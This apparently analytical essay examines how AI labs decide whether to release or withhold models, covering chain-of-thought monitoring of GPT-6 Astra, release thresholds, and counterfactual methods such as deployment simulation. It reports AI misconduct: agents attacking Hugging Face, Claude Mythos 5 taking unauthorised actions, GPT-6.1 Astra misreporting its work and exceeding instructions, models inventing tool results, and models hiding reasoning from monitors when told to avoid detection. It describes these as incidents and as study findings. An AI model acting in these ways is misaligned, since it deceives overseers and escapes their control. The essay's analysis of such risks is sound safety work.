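- **Commercial value.** A lab might want to keep a useful technique from its rivals or avoid bad publicity. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies developing self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

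- **Dual use.** Some safety research also makes models more capable or explains how to break their safeguards. Pachocki notes that learning from human feedback, an alignment method, was key to training early AI assistants.

- **Legal exposure.** Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that companies could face liability if they disclosed records of how their models behave in use.

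These accounts show that labs withhold some safety research and that at least one lab introduced formal obstacles to publication, but not how often each reason for withholding applies. The researcher who questioned lab staff was confident that labs withhold some research but described the discussion of commercial motives as speculative, and thought that the time needed to publish and modest results probably explained most unpublished work.

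Strauss and colleagues measured what companies publish by collecting papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classifying them with the help of an AI model. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) contributed to 383 papers on safety and reliability, about a sixth of their output. Six American universities contributed to 795, about an eighth of theirs. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with the high-stakes topics the study searched for, such as persuasion, misinformation and the use of AI in medicine or finance.

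Strauss and colleagues attribute much of this gap to commercial incentives, but a count of published papers can't distinguish research that companies withheld from research they never did. The universities had no products to protect, yet their share on the same topics was only 6%, probably in part because outsiders can't get the data. To measure how much safety research labs withhold, someone would need to count all the projects they finished, including unpublished ones.

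### A design that safety researchers wanted labs to avoid

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. People or other AI systems can check this *chain of thought* for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere recommended more research on this method, while acknowledging that it misses some misbehaviour. The method works only while models do much of their reasoning in readable text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk from before GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI researcher said that the most worrying threat was probably a move to designs whose internal reasoning nobody can read.

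OpenAI took a step in that direction with GPT-6 Astra. Just before the model's release in September 2026, The Information reported that it used *recurrent depth*, or a looped Transformer. A looped Transformer passes each token through some of its layers several times, rather than once as an ordinary Transformer does, so it does more of its work between one written token and the next. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

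Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it much further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad news if true, but welcomed this clarification.

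OpenAI's own tests then showed a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's reasoning could be monitored, compared with earlier models. Astra could do more without writing anything down, its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and it had more control over what it wrote. The most worrying findings came mainly from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found the model more opaque than its predecessors. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

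### What caused the decline

OpenAI thinks recurrent depth had little to do with the decline. It wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain the model's greater control over its written reasoning, though it was still investigating what did. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributed the overall fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Pachocki's essay lists three causes: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

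*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains everything. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. Astra's control over its written reasoning also grew during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that this stage of training reduced models' control. Recurrent depth is one possible explanation, but the article also suggests changes in the training data and accidental pressure on the written reasoning, and the size of the drop doesn't show which is responsible.

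The answer also depends on what Astra is compared with. If a lab runs a 32-layer model through all its layers twice, the model does twice as much computation between written tokens as it would if run once, but about as much as an ordinary 64-layer model. Looping therefore makes reasoning harder to read than in the same model run once, but not obviously harder than in the 64-layer model. The independent researcher Raschka compares looping with a larger model when he argues that the larger model would have the same effect. A critic who thinks the lab would otherwise have used a shallower model can reasonably compare Astra with the same model run once.

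Pachocki's factor of two does not settle the matter either. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers would let a model do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If so, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. But the article places little confidence in the exact figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. The comparison with GPT-4 is also little help in judging how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model against which OpenAI measured the decline.

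The most direct test would be to train a second Astra without loops but otherwise in the same way. That would mean paying for another full-size run, and the result might still need interpreting if the second model were less capable. So people still disagree about what the technique did, even though OpenAI used it when many researchers wanted labs to avoid it, and can observe the resulting model.

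Labs also have to decide how far to take recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops in Astra or a later model. Pachocki said at the launch that OpenAI would hold back further scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, but Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that the level was unclear. If loops caused much of the decline in monitorability, labs could reverse some of it by avoiding them. If OpenAI is right, avoiding loops would reduce efficiency for little benefit, and models would probably keep getting harder to monitor as they became more capable.

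## Withheld models and the standards for releasing the next one

After each release decision, a lab may tighten or loosen its standard for releasing the next model, but it doesn't know what would have happened if it had released the models it withheld. Some people expect this lack of knowledge to make labs too cautious, while others expect it to make them careless.

### Two opposed arguments

The argument that labs will become too cautious runs as follows.

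1. When a released model does serious harm, people notice and trace it to the lab.
2. When a lab withholds a model that would have been harmless, nobody can point to the mistake.
3. Decision-makers respond mainly to mistakes that they can see and that others may blame them for.
4. Incidents therefore tighten the standard, false alarms never loosen it, and the lab ends up rejecting models it should release.

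The argument that standards will erode starts from the other kind of missing outcome.

1. When withholding a model prevents harm, nothing happens, so nobody can point to the success.
2. The cost of withholding is plain, because the lab loses revenue and part of its lead.
3. People take the quiet as a sign that the lab had nothing to fear, especially if a rival releases something similar without disaster.
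4. Each withheld model therefore makes the next one harder to justify withholding, and the standard loosens.

Both arguments assume that harm is easy to see once a model is out, but some harms are hard to trace. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, anyone could learn who the victim was and whose agents had done it. If a model made spam slightly more convincing, thousands of people might each lose a little money and never connect the loss with the model. Pressure towards caution is therefore likely to be strong after dramatic incidents and weak when the damage is spread across many people.

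False alarms can also come to light. A lab may release the model later, or a rival may release a similar one, and if nothing bad happens, the original fear looks exaggerated. Wrongly blocked requests are even easier to find, because customers complain when their tasks stop. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking, and said it would keep adjusting them. Withheld models draw no such complaints because customers have never used them. False alarms therefore stay hidden mostly among models that a lab drops for good, which may include GPT-6.1 Astra.

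Withholding a model hurts a lab less clearly than the erosion argument implies. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news, but they evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Holding back a model can also be good publicity. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the developer Simon Willison, who called it "a great way to build buzz", although he thought Anthropic's caution over Mythos was probably justified.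 Would-be users lose out too, and their loss is about as hard to see as an averted harm.

Labs get blamed both for releasing models and for withholding them. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about danger, according to Axios. But on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Incidents probably lead to more forceful complaints, because their victims know what happened to them. Pressure to release is milder, but it comes every week from customers, investors and staff.

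Rivals can weaken or strengthen a standard. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But rivals also copy precautions. Explaining its February rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version in 2023. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is defending his own strategy, but the similar frameworks are public.

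The two pressures may also balance. Suppose a lab halves the highest risk it will accept after every incident and raises it by 5% after every harmless release. The limit stops drifting when about one release in 15 causes an incident, because at that rate the cuts and increases cancel out. If each increase were 1% instead, the rate would be about one in 71. Neither figure depends on how much damage an incident does or how useful the models are. A lab that adjusts its standard only by reacting to events could therefore settle at almost any level of risk without anyone deciding that it was acceptable.

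### A risk threshold tested from one side

Many release standards in effect let a lab release a model only if its estimated risk is below some limit. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of a serious incident and a lab builds 200 models. Half have a true risk of 5% and half a true risk of 15%. The lab's test correctly places 80% of each group above or below the limit.

| Estimated risk | Decision | Models in the group | Incidents the lab predicts if released | Incidents to expect if released | Incidents the lab can observe |
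|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 80 safer, 20 riskier | 5 | 7 | About 7 |
| 15% | Withhold | 20 safer, 80 riskier | 15 | 13 | None |

The test makes the same number of mistakes in each direction. But the lab sees about seven incidents where it predicted five, and concludes that its estimates are too low. It never learns that its estimates for the withheld models were too high by the same amount. If the lab adds two percentage points to every estimate, it will correct the error for released models but double it for withheld ones.

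A careful lab could avoid this by moving its estimates towards the average, to 7% and 13%, before deciding. To do that, it would need to know the mix of safer and riskier models among all those it builds, which it can't learn from the released models alone.

Incidents will tend to reveal a limit that is too high, but one that is too low can last, much as the hot stove effect leaves people with a bad opinion of an option they have stopped trying.

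This is a good reason to expect labs to be too cautious when incidents are fairly common. But when disasters are rare, a lab learns very little even from the models it releases. A lab that means to accept a 1% risk per release but is actually running a 5% risk has a 21% chance of getting through 30 releases without an incident. After that, its staff might well ask why they were taking so many precautions.

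### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave concerns about "malicious applications" as the reason. Much of the public discussion was about convincing fake news. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters straight away, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that a staged release gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

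When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models on a 10-point scale. The average score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

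OpenAI had also not solved the problem of detecting machine-written text. In August, it had written that a working detection system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI considered this too low to rely on alone but released the model anyway. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI therefore based its decision more on the lack of observed misuse, and on how little the full model seemed to add to the previous release, than on any solution to the original problem.

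Nobody knows how much the full GPT-2 would have helped propagandists if OpenAI had released it in February instead of November. The Decoder writes that the feared harms never materialised, which makes GPT-2 look like a false alarm, but that record covers only the months after the November release. By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers had released larger models by the time the full GPT-2 came out, so it gave a determined propagandist little that was new.

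Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release of GPT-2 had been particularly useful, because others could replicate the work so easily, but thought it might set a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one. Most labs instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. This standard was looser than withholding, but the safeguards that became normal went well beyond those OpenAI had applied to GPT-2.

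### The open-weight model OpenAI delayed in July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that a lab cannot take weights back once they are public, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

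The delay lasted less than four weeks. On August 5 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it had trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and reported that this version still fell short of the level it calls "High".

Altman had warned that a mistake would be permanent but had not predicted that the model would do harm, so a harmless release does not refute him. A few weeks of testing before an irreversible step can be worthwhile even if such tests usually find nothing. OpenAI found no reason to keep the model back and released it, so one cautious decision did not turn into lasting caution.

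The models run on users' own computers, where OpenAI keeps no logs, so it is hard to establish how people then used them. A lack of known incidents would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for these models than for ChatGPT.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and predicted that such abilities could reshape cybersecurity. It withheld the model from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic planned to refine safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models of this class widely available.

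Anthropic supplied much more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The British government's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

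Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with more safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that questions about hacking or biology are rerouted to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this rerouting happened in under 5% of sessions and that testing had found no universal jailbreak, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's warning that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage without safeguards.

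Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after the release, reviews the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits for known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four mistaken reports. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

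As the erosion argument predicts, sceptics also cited OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found this comparison misleading because some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview and several benchmarks were too easy to distinguish the two models. On newer tests, the version that partners received in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

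The quiet weeks before June 9 are weak evidence that the restriction was needless. Anthropic had limited access to organisations it trusted, and defenders used the time to search their software. Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported that models like Mythos had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Attacks with Mythos Preview would probably be rare if the restriction worked, but also if nobody would have misused the model anyway. Suppose the chance of a quiet period was 95% if the restriction was necessary and 98% if it was not. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that the restriction was necessary would then lower that estimate to 49%.

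It is uncertain how much defenders achieved in that time. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software, all of which the model had rated as serious. The reviewers judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as serious. But of the 1,596 findings Anthropic had sent to maintainers by May 22, only 97 had a confirmed fix, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. After five months, VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had updated its public ledger only twice, in bulk, which made the dates misleading.

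These figures weaken the claim that the nine weeks made open-source software much safer, though the ledger may be slow to record some repairs. Glasswing partners could work directly on their own products, and the open-source figures don't cover that work.

Counts of attacks could not settle the question either. If the number of recorded flaws doubled and attackers kept exploiting the same share, they would be exploiting twice as many flaws. But some of that increase could come from other developers' models, and the count would not show how many attacks a general release in April would have caused.

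Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep such abilities from criminals. If so, a restriction can only delay their access. Epoch AI estimated that, on the earlier trend, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits around November. That implies a lead of roughly seven months, of which Anthropic used about two before releasing Fable 5. The public record since June is evidence about a model of this class with safeguards, whereas the April forecast was about what could happen without them.

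### How labs changed their written standards in 2026

Anthropic changed its written standards the most. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that promise with a list of measures it plans to take whatever others do and a list of stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

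Part of Anthropic's evidence came from its own tests. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

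Anthropic's argument about rivals was a forecast. It wrote that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave no example of a precaution that had turned out to be needless, and said its existing safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost. Anthropic loosened the standard because it expected the next precautions to be too hard to take alone and could not prove the danger clearly enough to persuade others to join it.

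Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments apply only if it has evidence about where its competitors stand. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

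Later versions made smaller changes. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In July it revised its definition of when AI-run research speeds up progress enough to require stronger protections, citing issues raised in discussion.

The policy also contains a version of the one-sided test. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic has to consider whether its decisions since the last report to use powerful models internally still look reasonable given new information. It does not have to review its decisions to withhold a model in the same way.

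After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds. Under its existing definition of "critical", it also rated GPT-6 Astra critical for hacking, the first model it had placed at that level, after Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

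OpenAI cited unusually direct evidence for its new safeguards. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards OpenAI already used in its public products would have prevented the attack. These results are good evidence that the company had fixed a known weakness, but a test modelled on one incident may miss a different kind of failure. They also don't establish whether OpenAI could have released Astra safely with fewer precautions.

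Anthropic's practice also became stricter, though its written policy showed little sign of the change. The company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On November 30 Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said that the accompanying training delay was a precaution and that no incident had triggered it. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. Someone who followed only the written policy would have seen it loosen in February and missed the strictest steps of the year.

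### Which argument the cases support

Visible incidents led labs to tighten their standards in the summer of 2026, which is consistent with the argument about growing caution. Nothing so far shows that they tightened them too much. The longer history is also evidence against a steady drift towards caution. GPT-2 is the clearest apparent false alarm, and people could see this because OpenAI eventually released the model. After that, labs mostly moved away from withholding models.

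Some people reacted to Mythos Preview as the erosion argument predicted, taking the quiet release of GPT-5.5 as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. But Anthropic had loosened its policy in February, before it announced Mythos Preview, so this reaction was not the reason. Competition and ambiguous tests seem to have mattered more than any belief that earlier precautions had been wasted. Most plausibly, incidents tighten standards quickly, while commercial pressure and weak evidence of danger loosen them more gradually.

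Three cases are too few to establish an overall direction. If standards were equally likely to move either way after each case, they would have a one in four chance of moving the same way all three times. The cases are also unusual because the labs announced each decision and later released the model in some form. When a lab drops a model quietly, outsiders have no forecast to check and no later release to check it against. Under both arguments, the errors should be largest for these models.

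## Ways to estimate what a declined option would have done

To judge whether it was right to withhold a model, a lab needs a substitute outcome, which always comes from something slightly different from the declined option. The substitute is useful only if its source resembles that option in the ways that matter. The lab usually has to assume this resemblance, because checking it would require the missing outcome.

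Labs can estimate what a declined option would have done by simulating it, observing someone who chose it, trying a random sample of the options they would normally reject, or using a forecasting model to predict its consequences.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before OpenAI releases a model, it can have the model answer messages people have already sent to an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, in five steps.

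1. The lab takes recent conversations with its current model and picks users' messages from them at random. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.

2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

4. The lab fixes a grading procedure for each known or newly found kind and counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast, and the lab can use it in the release decision.

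5. If the lab releases the model, it applies the same procedure to real conversations and compares the rates.

The forecasts will be accurate only if people would use the new model much as they used the old one and the simulated product works like the real one.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. It made forecasts retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and made those for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It compared these forecasts with ones based on "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already uses these prompts in release decisions.

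The rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next in only 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, which they never got any of the models to produce, so they predicted no change each time. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

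A lab also can't know before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 forecasts that allow the comparison, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, mostly those whose rates changed a lot, but some of its errors were large.

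| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

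The simulation predicted the tripling in false reports about tools almost exactly. For the last row, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", the forecast was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the messages were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated product. That difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this.

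The figures for GPT-5.4 also slightly overstate what a lab knows when it decides. The team filed its original forecasts on March 6, before the release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release. These beat the challenging prompts, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

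Simulating deployment has a clear advantage over ordinary tests, which models often recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified at least 98.9% of material from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Simulations are therefore more likely to expose a model that behaves well only when it notices a test.

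### Forecasts that nobody can check

A lab can carry out the fifth step only for a model it releases. If OpenAI had cancelled GPT-5.4, it would still have a forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but it would have no sign that the figure was far too low. It also could not have traced the error to the simulated product, because that required conversations between GPT-5.4 and its users. All the evidence on the accuracy of deployment simulation comes from models that OpenAI considered fit for release, and the method may work less well for models it considered unfit. Labs probably withhold models that are unusual, and past conversations are a poorer guide to how people would use an unusual model.

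Even if the method is equally accurate for withheld models, it will produce false alarms. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a lab's limit for some misbehaviour is 30 cases per 100,000 replies and the forecast is 45, the true rate has about an even chance of being between 30 and 67.5. If the larger errors are as often too high as too low, there is a one in four chance that the true rate is below 30 and the model would have met the limit. That chance is higher if most of the lab's models are well within the limit, because a forecast above it is then more likely to be wrong.

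A simulation also can't measure the harm that bad replies would have done, because nobody acts on a replayed answer. Most people ignore some kinds of bad reply, while a single reply of another kind could help someone commit a serious crime. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

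Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of calls to outside tools during one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to live tools could cause the damage the lab is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, this second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network connections.

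An AI judge shown a real session and one simulated without any of this help mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulation had all of the help, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the original sessions. This is encouraging, but it tests the simulated tools on a model that behaves like the original. The record of the original session becomes less useful as the new model's behaviour diverges from it, and a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which turned to outside services without permission, may diverge just when it does something dangerous. Like ordinary tests of single agents, a replay also misses what happens when many agents interact.

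Outsiders can run a rougher version of this method without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues tested it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and were right about which of two models was better in 64% of comparisons. An auditor could use this method to check a lab's claims about a withheld model, but only if the lab let the auditor run the model.

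### Strict and lenient judges

Some judges release people whom others would have jailed, so outcomes from the lenient judges' cases can stand in for those missing from the strict judges' cases, without any simulation. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the lenient judges' cases to test whether a computer program would make better decisions than the strict judges.

Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss their court date. The strict judge releases 60, and 9 of them miss theirs. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the researchers remove the 30 riskiest. That leaves 60 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the outcomes for all of them are known. If only 6 of them missed court, the program chose better than the strict judge.

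The two judges can be compared in the same way as the two review panels. For every 100 defendants, the lenient judge released 30 more people and had 9 more failures to appear, so the strict judge jailed about 21 more people who would have appeared. The figures can't be used to estimate how many of the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have appeared.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out the conditions for this kind of reasoning. The choice of judge must be unrelated to anything about the defendants that is missing from the file, which random assignment ensures. The judges must differ in how readily they release people, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release.

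Estimating the failure rate for all defendants requires a further assumption. Dividing the additional failures by the additional releases gives 9/30, or 30%. Chen and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the overall rate only if the effect of the choice of judge on a defendant's release is unrelated to how risky that defendant is. That assumption fails in the example, because the overall rate can't be 30%. Even if all 10 defendants jailed by the lenient judge had failed to appear, that judge's total would have been 28 in 100. Judges who release the safest people first will generally violate the assumption. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many purposes and also derive ranges that don't require it.

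De-Arteaga and colleagues warned that the method doesn't work where all decision-makers agree. It therefore can't help with a model or experiment that every AI lab turns down.

### Rivals and open-weight developers

When one lab withholds a model and another later releases a similar one, the second lab corresponds to the lenient judge. Open-weight developers are the most useful for this comparison because anyone can examine their models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This suggests that such a comparison takes about that long to become available in cybersecurity.

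Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted in June, now has a close counterpart in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on three simulated networks and found that they performed about equally well (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so how people use Kimi K3.1 Pro will be some of the best available evidence of how they would have used Mythos 5 without safeguards.

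Researchers can run their own experiments on an open-weight model without asking its developer. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. With a withheld model, outsiders depend on the tests the lab chooses to run or allow.

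Using a later release to estimate what a withheld model would have done can mislead in both directions. The later release probably does less damage than an earlier one would have, because defenders have had months to repair their software with closed models of similar skill. But if the later model is open-weight, it may do more damage than the withheld model would have, because the lab would have kept its own model behind filters and watched for misuse. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so we can't assume they cancel.

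A lab has stronger evidence of what an unprotected release would have done if the later release goes badly. If criminals do great damage with an open-weight model even after half a year of repairs, they could probably have done at least as much before the repairs, unless they needed that time to learn how to use such models. If little happens, the withheld model may have been harmless, or the repairs may have worked.

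Two models with similar scores on one measure can also differ in other ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used general benchmark scores to estimate the gap on December 3, which was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model. A lab that waits three months for an open-weight equivalent may therefore get one that matches its withheld model in general ability but is still worse at hacking. The comparison is even weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI dropped it for misreporting its work and exceeding its instructions, and a rival's model could match it on every test of ability without having either fault.

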